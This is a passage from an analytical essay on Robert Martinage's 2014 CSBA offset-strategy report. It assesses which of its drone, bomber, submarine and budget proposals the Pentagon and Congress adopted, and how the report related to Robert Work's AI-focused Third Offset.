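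The MQ-25's costs don't support his savings argument either. The Pentagon's 2026 estimate was $19.4 billion for the whole programme, or $255.8 million per aircraft including development, according to the Congressional Research Service's *MQ-25 Stingray*. The Pentagon also raised its estimate of operating costs, partly because it had recalculated manpower, fuel and maintenance. These figures suggest that uncrewed aircraft aren't necessarily cheap, though a small fleet of tankers is a poor test of what a large fleet of strike drones would have cost.

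#### Other drones and the bomber

The MQ-X never became a programme. The Air Force had dropped an earlier project of that name in 2012, and Martinage was in effect asking for a more ambitious version. Its closest equivalent today is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a drone that flies with manned fighters and carries extra missiles for them. Prototypes from General Atomics and Anduril both flew in 2025. The Air Force gave their combat radius as more than 700 nautical miles, well under half of what Martinage wanted for the carrier drone. They are also meant to be cheap enough that the Air Force can lose many of them, whereas he wanted more expensive aircraft that could hunt alone for a day or two. He had hoped drones would replace some of the fighters, but the Air Force mostly wants them to make its fighters more effective.

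Secrecy makes the surveillance drone harder to judge. In December 2013 the trade press reported that the Air Force was already testing a large stealthy drone, the RQ-180, which sounds much like the aircraft in the report. Martinage had held senior posts with access to secret programmes and could not have written openly about them. He may have been arguing for buying more of an aircraft that already existed.

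The bomber is Martinage's clearest success, at least in the plans. Tirpak (2014), in Air Force Magazine's *Aperture* column, listed it among the report's winners, since Martinage wanted to speed up the program and buy more than the 80 to 100 aircraft then planned. Northrop Grumman won the contract in October 2015, and the aircraft, now called the B-21, first flew in November 2023. In 2025 Congress provided $4.5 billion to expand production. The Air Force's stated goal that year was "at least 100" aircraft, which is the top of the earlier range but not clearly more.

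The report did not cause any of these developments. Defense Secretary Robert Gates had approved the bomber by early 2011, and the Air Force asked companies for proposals in July 2014, before the report came out. Martinage had more chance to influence the bomber in his earlier Pentagon work on long-range strike than at a think tank.

### Undersea weapons

Martinage's plan relied on American submarines, but in his briefing slides he projected that the fleet's undersea payload capacity would fall to 38 percent of its 2014 level by 2028. The Navy planned to retire all four of its converted Ohio-class submarines, which carry up to 154 Tomahawk cruise missiles each, by that year. Older attack submarines were also leaving the fleet faster than new ones arrived.

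#### The Virginia Payload Module

The Navy's answer was to lengthen its new Virginia-class attack submarines. The Virginia Payload Module is an extra section of hull behind the sail with four wide tubes, each holding seven Tomahawks. It raises the number of Tomahawks a Virginia can carry from 12 to 40. Martinage made the module a top priority and wanted the Navy to fund it fully.

In December 2019 the Navy ordered nine Virginia-class submarines, eight of them lengthened with the Virginia Payload Module. It needs 22 of the lengthened submarines to replace the 616 missiles that its four Ohio-class submarines carry. In April 2024 the Navy said that the 2019 batch was about two years late, and in 2025 the shipyards were finishing little more than one attack submarine a year against a target of two. At that rate the replacement would take until well into the 2040s. Martinage was right about the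 gap and about needing more than the module to fill it.

The module was also the Navy's own plan before Martinage wrote about it, as he says, and so was the submarine-launched missile he wanted for hitting targets deep inland. A rocket would accelerate the missile to very high speed, and it would then glide to its target. The Pentagon had worked on such weapons for years, and its current version, Conventional Prompt Strike, is supposed to go on Virginia-class submarines as well as surface ships. GAO found that the Pentagon planned to spend at least $50 billion on the missile across several programmes. Flight tests from the Navy's Zumwalt-class destroyers had slipped from 2025 to 2027, and quality problems kept production well below the goal of 12 missiles a year, which would itself be very few for a war with China.

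#### Pods and towed modules

Martinage's more original ideas would have put missiles outside the submarine. DARPA was developing pods that could lie on the ocean floor for years, four to six kilometres down, and rise to the surface when signalled. DARPA had decoys, jammers and small surveillance drones in mind as payloads, but Martinage wanted to put three or four weapons in each pod.

He also proposed a much larger container that a submarine would tow into position and anchor to the continental shelf for months at a time. It would be about 200 feet long, displace 3,000 to 4,000 tons and have 12 wide tubes. If each tube held seven Tomahawks, as the Virginia's tubes do, one container would carry 84 missiles, more than twice as many as a lengthened Virginia. It would be about half the size of the submarine towing it. The report says little about how to stop an enemy from finding the container,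 cutting it loose or stealing it.

Neither idea became a publicly announced Navy weapons programme. This is a serious loss to the plan in the case of the towed container, which ranked among the report's five most versatile systems.

#### Unmanned submarines

Large unmanned submarines did slightly better. Martinage wanted them to lay mines, gather intelligence and hunt ships in shallow water where a manned submarine would be at risk. He singled out a Navy research project for a vehicle that submarines could carry. That project led to Snakehead, which the Navy moved to cancel in 2022, partly because too few submarines would be able to carry it. The Navy kept Boeing's Orca, a much bigger vehicle that sails from port. Congressional auditors found in 2022 that Orca was at least three years late and $242 million over its original cost, and the Navy received the first test vehicle in December 2023.

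Martinage's cheaper recommendations fared best. To save money, he wanted the Navy to adapt missiles it already owned, for example by giving the Tomahawk an anti-ship warhead and using the Standard air-defence missile against more kinds of target. In February 2016 Defense Secretary Ash Carter announced anti-ship versions of both. Since 2012 the Pentagon had run an office for finding new uses for old weapons, so the idea was already circulating there before Martinage's report.

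### Paying for it

Martinage argued that the military had more aircraft and ships than it needed for safe or moderately dangerous places and far too few for the most dangerous ones. He proposed moving money from the first group to the second. He would fund N-UCAS, for instance, first with the UCLASS development budget and later with some of the money for the F-35C, the carrier version of the F-35 stealth fighter, and for the F/A-XX, the planned replacement for the Super Hornet.

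| Proposed cut | What happened |
|---|---|
| Fewer manned fighters and F-35s, and possibly no F-35C | The F-35C entered service in 2019. In 2025 the Marine Corps raised its planned purchase from 67 to 140. |
| At least one fewer aircraft carrier | The Pentagon proposed retiring the Harry S. Truman early in 2019, and the White House reversed the decision within two months. |
| Fewer large destroyers | The Navy kept buying about two a year. |
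| Fewer Army combat brigades | The active Army went from 45 to 31, mostly through cuts it had announced in June 2013. |
| Cheaper support ships in place of some amphibious warships | In 2022 Congress required the Navy to keep at least 31 amphibious warships. |
| No Amphibious Combat Vehicle, the Marines' new armoured troop carrier | The Marine Corps chose a builder in 2018 and declared the vehicle operational in 2020. |

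Only the Army cut went through, and the Army had decided on most of it more than a year before the report. The F/A-XX also survived, and Congress gave it $750 million in 2025. Martinage hoped to save money on bases and personnel too, but Congress has not approved a new round of base closures since 2005. Starting in 2018, it replaced the military's retirement system with a less generous pension and a savings plan, though it had set up the commission behind that reform well before the report came out in October 2014.

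Part of the explanation is probably that budget deals in 2015 and 2018 raised the spending caps, so Congress could pay for the B-21 without giving up a carrier. Each of the threatened programmes also had a constituency, while the drones that would have replaced them had almost none. Because the cuts weren't made, the Navy had little room for a second major strike aircraft alongside the F-35C, which makes the loss of N-UCAS less surprising.

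The Marine Corps came closest to following Martinage's method, though he had not proposed the particular cuts it made. In 2020 its commandant, General David Berger, gave up all of the Corps's tanks and most of its towed artillery to pay for missiles and drones that could threaten Chinese ships.

### Rail guns, lasers and missiles on land

Martinage wanted lasers and rail guns because each shot would cost a small fraction of what a missile interceptor does. Rail guns use electricity instead of gunpowder to fire a solid projectile. He wanted both weapons first for carrier groups and for bases some distance from the fighting.

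The Navy stopped funding its rail gun in 2021, citing tight budgets, the difficulty of fitting the gun into a ship's combat system, and other promising weapons. In December 2025, President Trump announced a new class of battleship whose design included a rail gun. Lasers have made steadier progress. The Navy put a 30-kilowatt laser on the USS Ponce in 2014 and later a 60-kilowatt one on the destroyer Preble, which tested it against a drone. Lasers of this size can burn through drones and small boats. Stopping a ballistic missile would take far more power, so the Navy still depends on interceptors against the DF-21D.

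Land-based missiles fared much better. Martinage suggested that American ground troops help allies set up missile batteries and minefields like those he counted on in a war over Taiwan. In April 2024 the Army took its Typhon launcher, which can fire Tomahawks, to the northern Philippines. A year later the Marines brought a remotely operated truck with anti-ship missiles to the Batanes Islands, between Luzon and Taiwan. Ukraine had already sunk the Russian cruiser Moskva in 2022 with two missiles fired from shore.

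Martinage deserves credit for including these weapons when the Army had no anti-ship missile, but others were also arguing for them, and he cites an earlier RAND study of land-based missiles in the western Pacific. An arms control treaty with Russia barred the United States from fielding ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, so the Army could not have deployed Typhon until the United States withdrew in August 2019.

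## How Congress, the Pentagon and other analysts received the report

Martinage's report came out on 27 October 2014, and journalists asked whether it reflected the Pentagon's views. Four days later, Aviation Week's *New Strategy Would Cut F-35s, Boost Bombers and UAVs* (2014) gave it "far more weight than usual", because a source directly involved in producing the report said that Robert Work and his senior advisers had led the drafting. Martinage told the magazine that he could "neither confirm nor deny" the extent of Work's role. Defense Daily's *CSBA* described the report as Martinage's response to the Pentagon's effort.

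Ben FitzGerald of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, told Aviation Week that the most dangerous increases in American costs were those Americans imposed on themselves, as when they used a $500,000 weapon to destroy a pickup truck. But he also thought that a country could not regain a lost advantage over a near-equal rival. Both points fit Martinage's plan, which kept cheaper forces for safer places and spent the new money on the hardest fights.

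On 8 December Martinage presented the report on Capitol Hill with Randy Forbes, the seapower subcommittee's chairman, and Derek Kilmer, a Democrat from Washington state. By then the think tank was using the Pentagon's label, and its event page, CSBA's *Toward a Third Offset Strategy* (2014), replaced the "New" in the report's title with "Third".

Forbes endorsed the strategy "with some exceptions", according to Seapower Magazine's *CSBA Offers ‘Offset Strategy’ in Face of U.S. Military Capacity, Capability Gaps* (2014). He said the country could not "build our way out, or buy our way out" of its difficulties. He also called the proposal a focused answer to A2/AD weapons rather than the broad defence strategy the country needed. The magazine did not list his exceptions, but aircraft carriers may have been one, since Martinage wanted at least one fewer and a shipyard in Forbes's home state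 builds all of them. Forbes joined CSBA's board in 2017, after leaving Congress.

### Work's part in the report

Work joined CSBA after retiring from the Marine Corps in 2001 and rose to vice president for strategic studies, according to *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021), a RAND study for the Pentagon's Joint History Office. He and Martinage left CSBA for government in 2009, and Martinage later served under him at the Navy.

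Work had already argued for some of the report's main proposals. In 2007 and 2008, he and Thomas Ehrhard, a retired Air Force colonel then at CSBA, published two papers in favour of a stealthy combat drone for carriers. The host of a 2020 Brookings event later introduced Ehrhard as "one of the great architects of the Third Offset". According to Aviation Week, Work ordered a study of alternatives to the F-35B and F-35C in July 2011, when he was the Navy's second-ranking civilian. The magazine also says his influence helped stall the Navy's plans for a less capable carrier drone.

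Work also drew on Martinage's earlier ideas. In 2001 Martinage and Michael Vickers wrote up the lessons of *Future Warfare 20XX*, a series of wargames that CSBA had run with the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. The American players faced a "large peer competitor" modelled on a rising China, with advanced weapons to keep ships and aircraft away. The games also made heavy use of unmanned vehicles. Work studied this material at CSBA, and in January 2014 he and Shawn Brimley published the CNAS study *20YY: Preparing for War in the Robotic Age*. Gentile and colleagues see the similar title as a sign of continuity.

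Martinage and Work had shared these ideas for more than a decade, so the report's resemblance to Work's views is weak evidence that Work directed it. The claim that he led the drafting depends on one anonymous source. Pentagon officials lent it some support when they suggested to Tirpak that Work had strongly influenced the analysis. Martinage's answer adds a little more, since an author who had worked alone could have denied the claim. Work was probably involved in some way, but the public evidence doesn't establish that he was in charge.

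### The House hearing

Forbes's subcommittee had already questioned Martinage and three other analysts on 2 December. All four agreed that American forces could no longer count on safe bases or control of the air and sea, but they disagreed about how much Congress could decide before the Pentagon had worked out how it would fight.

Brimley, then director of studies at CNAS, gave Martinage the strongest support. He told the House Armed Services Committee that the report's spending priorities were "an excellent guide for the budget cycles ahead". He argued that the United States had gained a lead by adopting guided weapons first, and now had to plan for opponents almost as good at using them. He wanted cheaper defences against missiles, carriers that could strike from beyond enemy range, more weapons in each ship's magazine, and networks that would survive attack.

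Brimley had already named UCLASS as a test of the Pentagon's seriousness. When Representative Mike Coffman asked whether the Navy should keep 11 carriers, Brimley replied that the ships were a sunk cost and that what mattered was what flew off them. That answer was more comfortable for the Navy than Martinage's, which included cutting a carrier.

Brimley had written *20YY* with Work earlier that year, so he was hardly an independent judge. He joked that if Congress invited "a bunch of defense nerds like us", they would basically all agree. He suggested that Forbes also call officials responsible for particular regions.

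Andrew Hunter of CSIS disagreed with the form of Martinage's proposal. He thought an offset strategy should name a few capabilities, the operations they would make possible and a plan for developing the technology, rather than give "a list of platform-specific investments", which could come later through the budget. He argued that each service defends its own ships and aircraft once a strategy names them, whereas any service can compete to provide a capability. What happened to the cuts Martinage proposed largely supports Hunter's argument.

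Hunter also saw "a real danger" in planning only for the most demanding wars, because the military had a very wide range of tasks under the government's own strategy documents. Hunter said that nobody knew where the next fight would be, and Forbes recalled that Ike Skelton, a former committee chairman, used to count about 13 conflicts during his time in Congress, 12 of them unpredicted.

David Ochmanek of RAND went further and called it premature to say what roles particular forces would play. He wanted repeated wargames in which officers tested new ideas against a thinking opponent, and said the Pentagon's capacity for this kind of joint analysis had "atrophied". He said the planners of the 1970s succeeded because they worked on specific problems, such as how to delay the second wave of a Soviet attack. He proposed two such problems for the present: how to keep forces alive near the enemy,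 and how to hit enemy forces on the move in the first hours of a war.

Representative Colleen Hanabusa of Hawaii pointed out that Congress had to approve money each year whether or not the analysis was ready. "We set policy by acquisition," she said. Martinage agreed that the country was already building the Air Force and Navy of 2030 and 2040. He also supported more wargaming, but he was fairly sure that several projects would matter whatever it showed, including the longer Virginia-class submarine, UCLASS, lasers and unmanned submarines, and he said the details could come later.

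This answer is reasonable for the submarine, since few alternatives could do its job. It is weaker for UCLASS, because the Navy and Martinage disagreed about the details, and a vote for the programme could have paid for either the Navy's aircraft or his.

Ochmanek and Martinage also differed over bases. Ochmanek hoped to keep using bases near the enemy by dispersing aircraft to simple airfields, repairing runways quickly and storing fuel in portable bladders, although he admitted that nobody yet knew how to make this work. Martinage said the two worst assumptions in American planning were that airfields, carriers and tankers would be safe close to the enemy, and that American forces could freely use space and the radio spectrum. Longer-range aircraft would reduce the need for nearby bases, but most of those aircraft were a decade or more away.

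Hanabusa also asked how the Pentagon could turn towards the Pacific if the services kept splitting the budget about equally. Martinage replied that he could not yet say what the shares would be, but that an offset was only one part of defence policy and ground forces would still have important roles in fighting insurgents and terrorists. Expanding on this in his January 2015 interview with Small Wars Journal, he said the aim was to put at risk what an opponent valued, sometimes by breaking down its defences and sometimes by attacking in another way that made them irrelevant. He also conceded that, in Europe, the NATO troops who mattered most would probably be those already on the ground before a crisis, and that the Army might have to move back towards permanent bases abroad. This is in some tension with the report's proposal to cut Army brigades, though a smaller army could still station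 more of its troops in Europe.

### Work's Third Offset and its turn to AI

Nineteen days after CSBA published the report, Hagel announced the Defense Innovation Initiative, the first official name for the Pentagon's third offset. His memo of 15 November 2014 put Work in charge. A panel of senior civilians and officers met quarterly to push the effort forward, and a group of mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, known as the Breakfast Club, prepared the panel's work.

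According to Gentile and colleagues, Work and two aides had settled on the outline in June 2014, before Martinage's report came out. It had five lines of effort: treating China and Russia as competitors, developing new ways to fight, encouraging innovation, wargaming, and deciding which new weapons to reveal and which to hide.

Work added technical detail to the strategy in a speech at CNAS on 14 December 2015. He listed five elements, only some of which resemble Martinage's proposals.

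| Work's list, December 2015 | Closest match in Martinage's report |
|---|---|
| Learning machines that find patterns in data or respond to attacks faster than people can | Autonomy that keeps a drone working when it loses its data link |
| Human–machine collaboration, in which computers help people make decisions | A battle management system that matches targets with aircraft, ships and submarines |
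| Assisted human operations, such as wearable electronics for troops | No close match |
| Human–machine combat teaming, in which crews fight alongside unmanned craft | Unmanned submarines that extend the reach of manned ones, and drones that mostly hunt alone |
| Networked, partly autonomous weapons that can withstand jamming and cyberattack | Backups for GPS and satellite communications |

Martinage's plan started from range, stealth and endurance, with automation supporting them, while Robert Work started from the speed of decisions. He thought AI could help American commanders understand a battle sooner than their opponents and act first, which would be useful even with existing aircraft and ships. Gentile and colleagues trace much of this thinking to a June 2016 study of autonomy by the Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon. By 2017 CNA, a research organisation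 that works for the Navy, was describing the Third Offset as centred on AI, human–machine collaboration and autonomous systems.

The budget was closer to Martinage's priorities than Work's list was. In February 2016 David Ignatius reported in the Washington Post that the Pentagon planned to spend $3 billion on undersea systems, $3 billion on weapons to counter threats such as a long-range Chinese attack on the fleet, $3 billion on human–machine teaming and drone swarms, and $1.7 billion on cyber and electronic systems that used AI. The Pentagon abandoned UCLASS that month.

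#### Small projects instead of large trades

Work and Martinage also had different ideas about how to change the Pentagon. Martinage wanted to cut large programmes to pay for new ones. Work had concluded from events in the 1970s that the services would resist an order to drop their existing plans, but that small successes might win them over. His allies therefore looked for quick projects. The budget of the Strategic Capabilities Office, which found new uses for existing weapons, grew from $125 million in 2014 to $530 million in 2016.

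The Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), a new office in Silicon Valley, signed contracts with technology companies in an average of 60 days. One $1.5 million project gave Navy SEALs small drones that could enter a building first and map the rooms, whereas Martinage's new aircraft would have cost many billions of dollars. Raj Shah, who ran DIUx, told Gentile and colleagues that the Pentagon would have rejected a proposal costing billions without considering it.

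Even the modest approach met resistance. Several officials recalled that the services were protecting their numbers of brigades, squadrons and ships. Jim McCarthy, a former Navy planner, answered that the Navy accepted the case for modernisation but could not modernise much unless it was willing to "stop doing something". Martinage had listed things to stop doing, but Work lacked the power to impose the list on the services and Congress.

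Ochmanek's request for wargames fared better. In February 2015 Work sent Pentagon leaders a memo complaining that their ability to test ideas with wargames had "atrophied", the same word Ochmanek had used two months earlier. Work created a fund for wargames and required anyone who used it to put their preliminary findings in a shared archive.

#### After Work

The best-known AI project, Project Maven, came near the end, in April 2017, when Work set it up to help analysts process huge amounts of drone video from Iraq and Syria. Google worked on it until employees protested against taking part in "the business of war". This was embarrassing because the strategy depended on commercial technology.

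Work left in July 2017. Jim Mattis, the new defence secretary, saw the Third Offset as a way to get new capabilities, not as a strategy. Work's successor, Patrick Shanahan, chaired the senior panel only once, and it last met in the summer of 2018. Parts of the effort continued after the name fell out of use. DIUx became permanent that August, and Kathryn Harris, who had worked on the panel, said its discussions of Maven led to the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In 2023 a later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous weapons within two years, whereas Martinage had proposed small fleets of large stealthy drones.

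### The report's influence and later criticism

Gentile and colleagues judge that the Third Offset's main success was intellectual. The 2018 National Defense Strategy called China a strategic competitor, put competition between states ahead of terrorism and singled out AI and autonomy. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon strategist at the time, told them the strategy could not have existed without the Third Offset. They add that nobody can prove a direct link. Their evidence comes largely from interviews with people who had worked on the effort and had reason to think well of it.

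They cite Martinage's report only in a footnote about the 1970s. Work told them that he got the term "offset", and the idea of a third one, from a talk by Paul Kaminski, who had led work on stealth technology under William Perry. The talk went online in January 2014, nine months before the report. This is fairly strong evidence that Martinage did not give the Pentagon its idea, but weaker evidence that he had no effect at all, since officials may remember their own meetings better than a think tank's paper. If Work did help to shape the report, it may have been more useful to him for testing ideas in public than as a source of them.

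The report may have been most useful to outsiders, because it was far more specific than the Pentagon's speeches. In October 2016, CSIS's *Assessing the Third Offset Strategy* still defined the effort broadly, as a search for the next generation of "concepts and capabilities". A month later, the journal of Japan's naval staff college published a translation of the report's summary, Martinage's *新たな相殺戦略に向けて*. The translator called the strategy very important for following where the American military was going. By then the report was a risky guide to that direction, because the Pentagon had already dropped UCLASS.

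*Battlefield Singularity*, Elsa Kania's 2017 CNAS report, describes how Chinese strategists also studied the Third Offset closely, but their concern was the Pentagon's work on AI and autonomy. The strategy was meant to restore an American lead, but it also gave China a reason to invest in the same technology.

The RAND historians are sceptical of the story behind all three offsets. Officials in the 1950s did not call their policy an offset, and nobody knows whether either Cold War strategy would have stopped a Soviet invasion. Stephanie O'Sullivan, a senior intelligence official who helped lead Work's panel, said that the "myth" of the earlier offsets gave people permission to think differently. Gentile and colleagues conclude that its accuracy is "beside the point". That may be fair in Work's case, since he needed a persuasive story, but Martinage drew nine practical lessons from the same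 history, and their reliability depends on its accuracy.

CSIS criticized the strategy in 2025, arguing that there had been nothing to offset. Much of Martinage's plan depends on bombers and deep strikes, but the Stimson Center's *The Future of American Airpower* (2026) argues that large bomber fleets have never achieved results worth their cost, and that destroying targets far behind enemy lines has limited effects. This is a serious objection to bombing the Chinese mainland, but it applies less to using bombers to lay mines and sink an invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait, where the targets would be the attacking forces.
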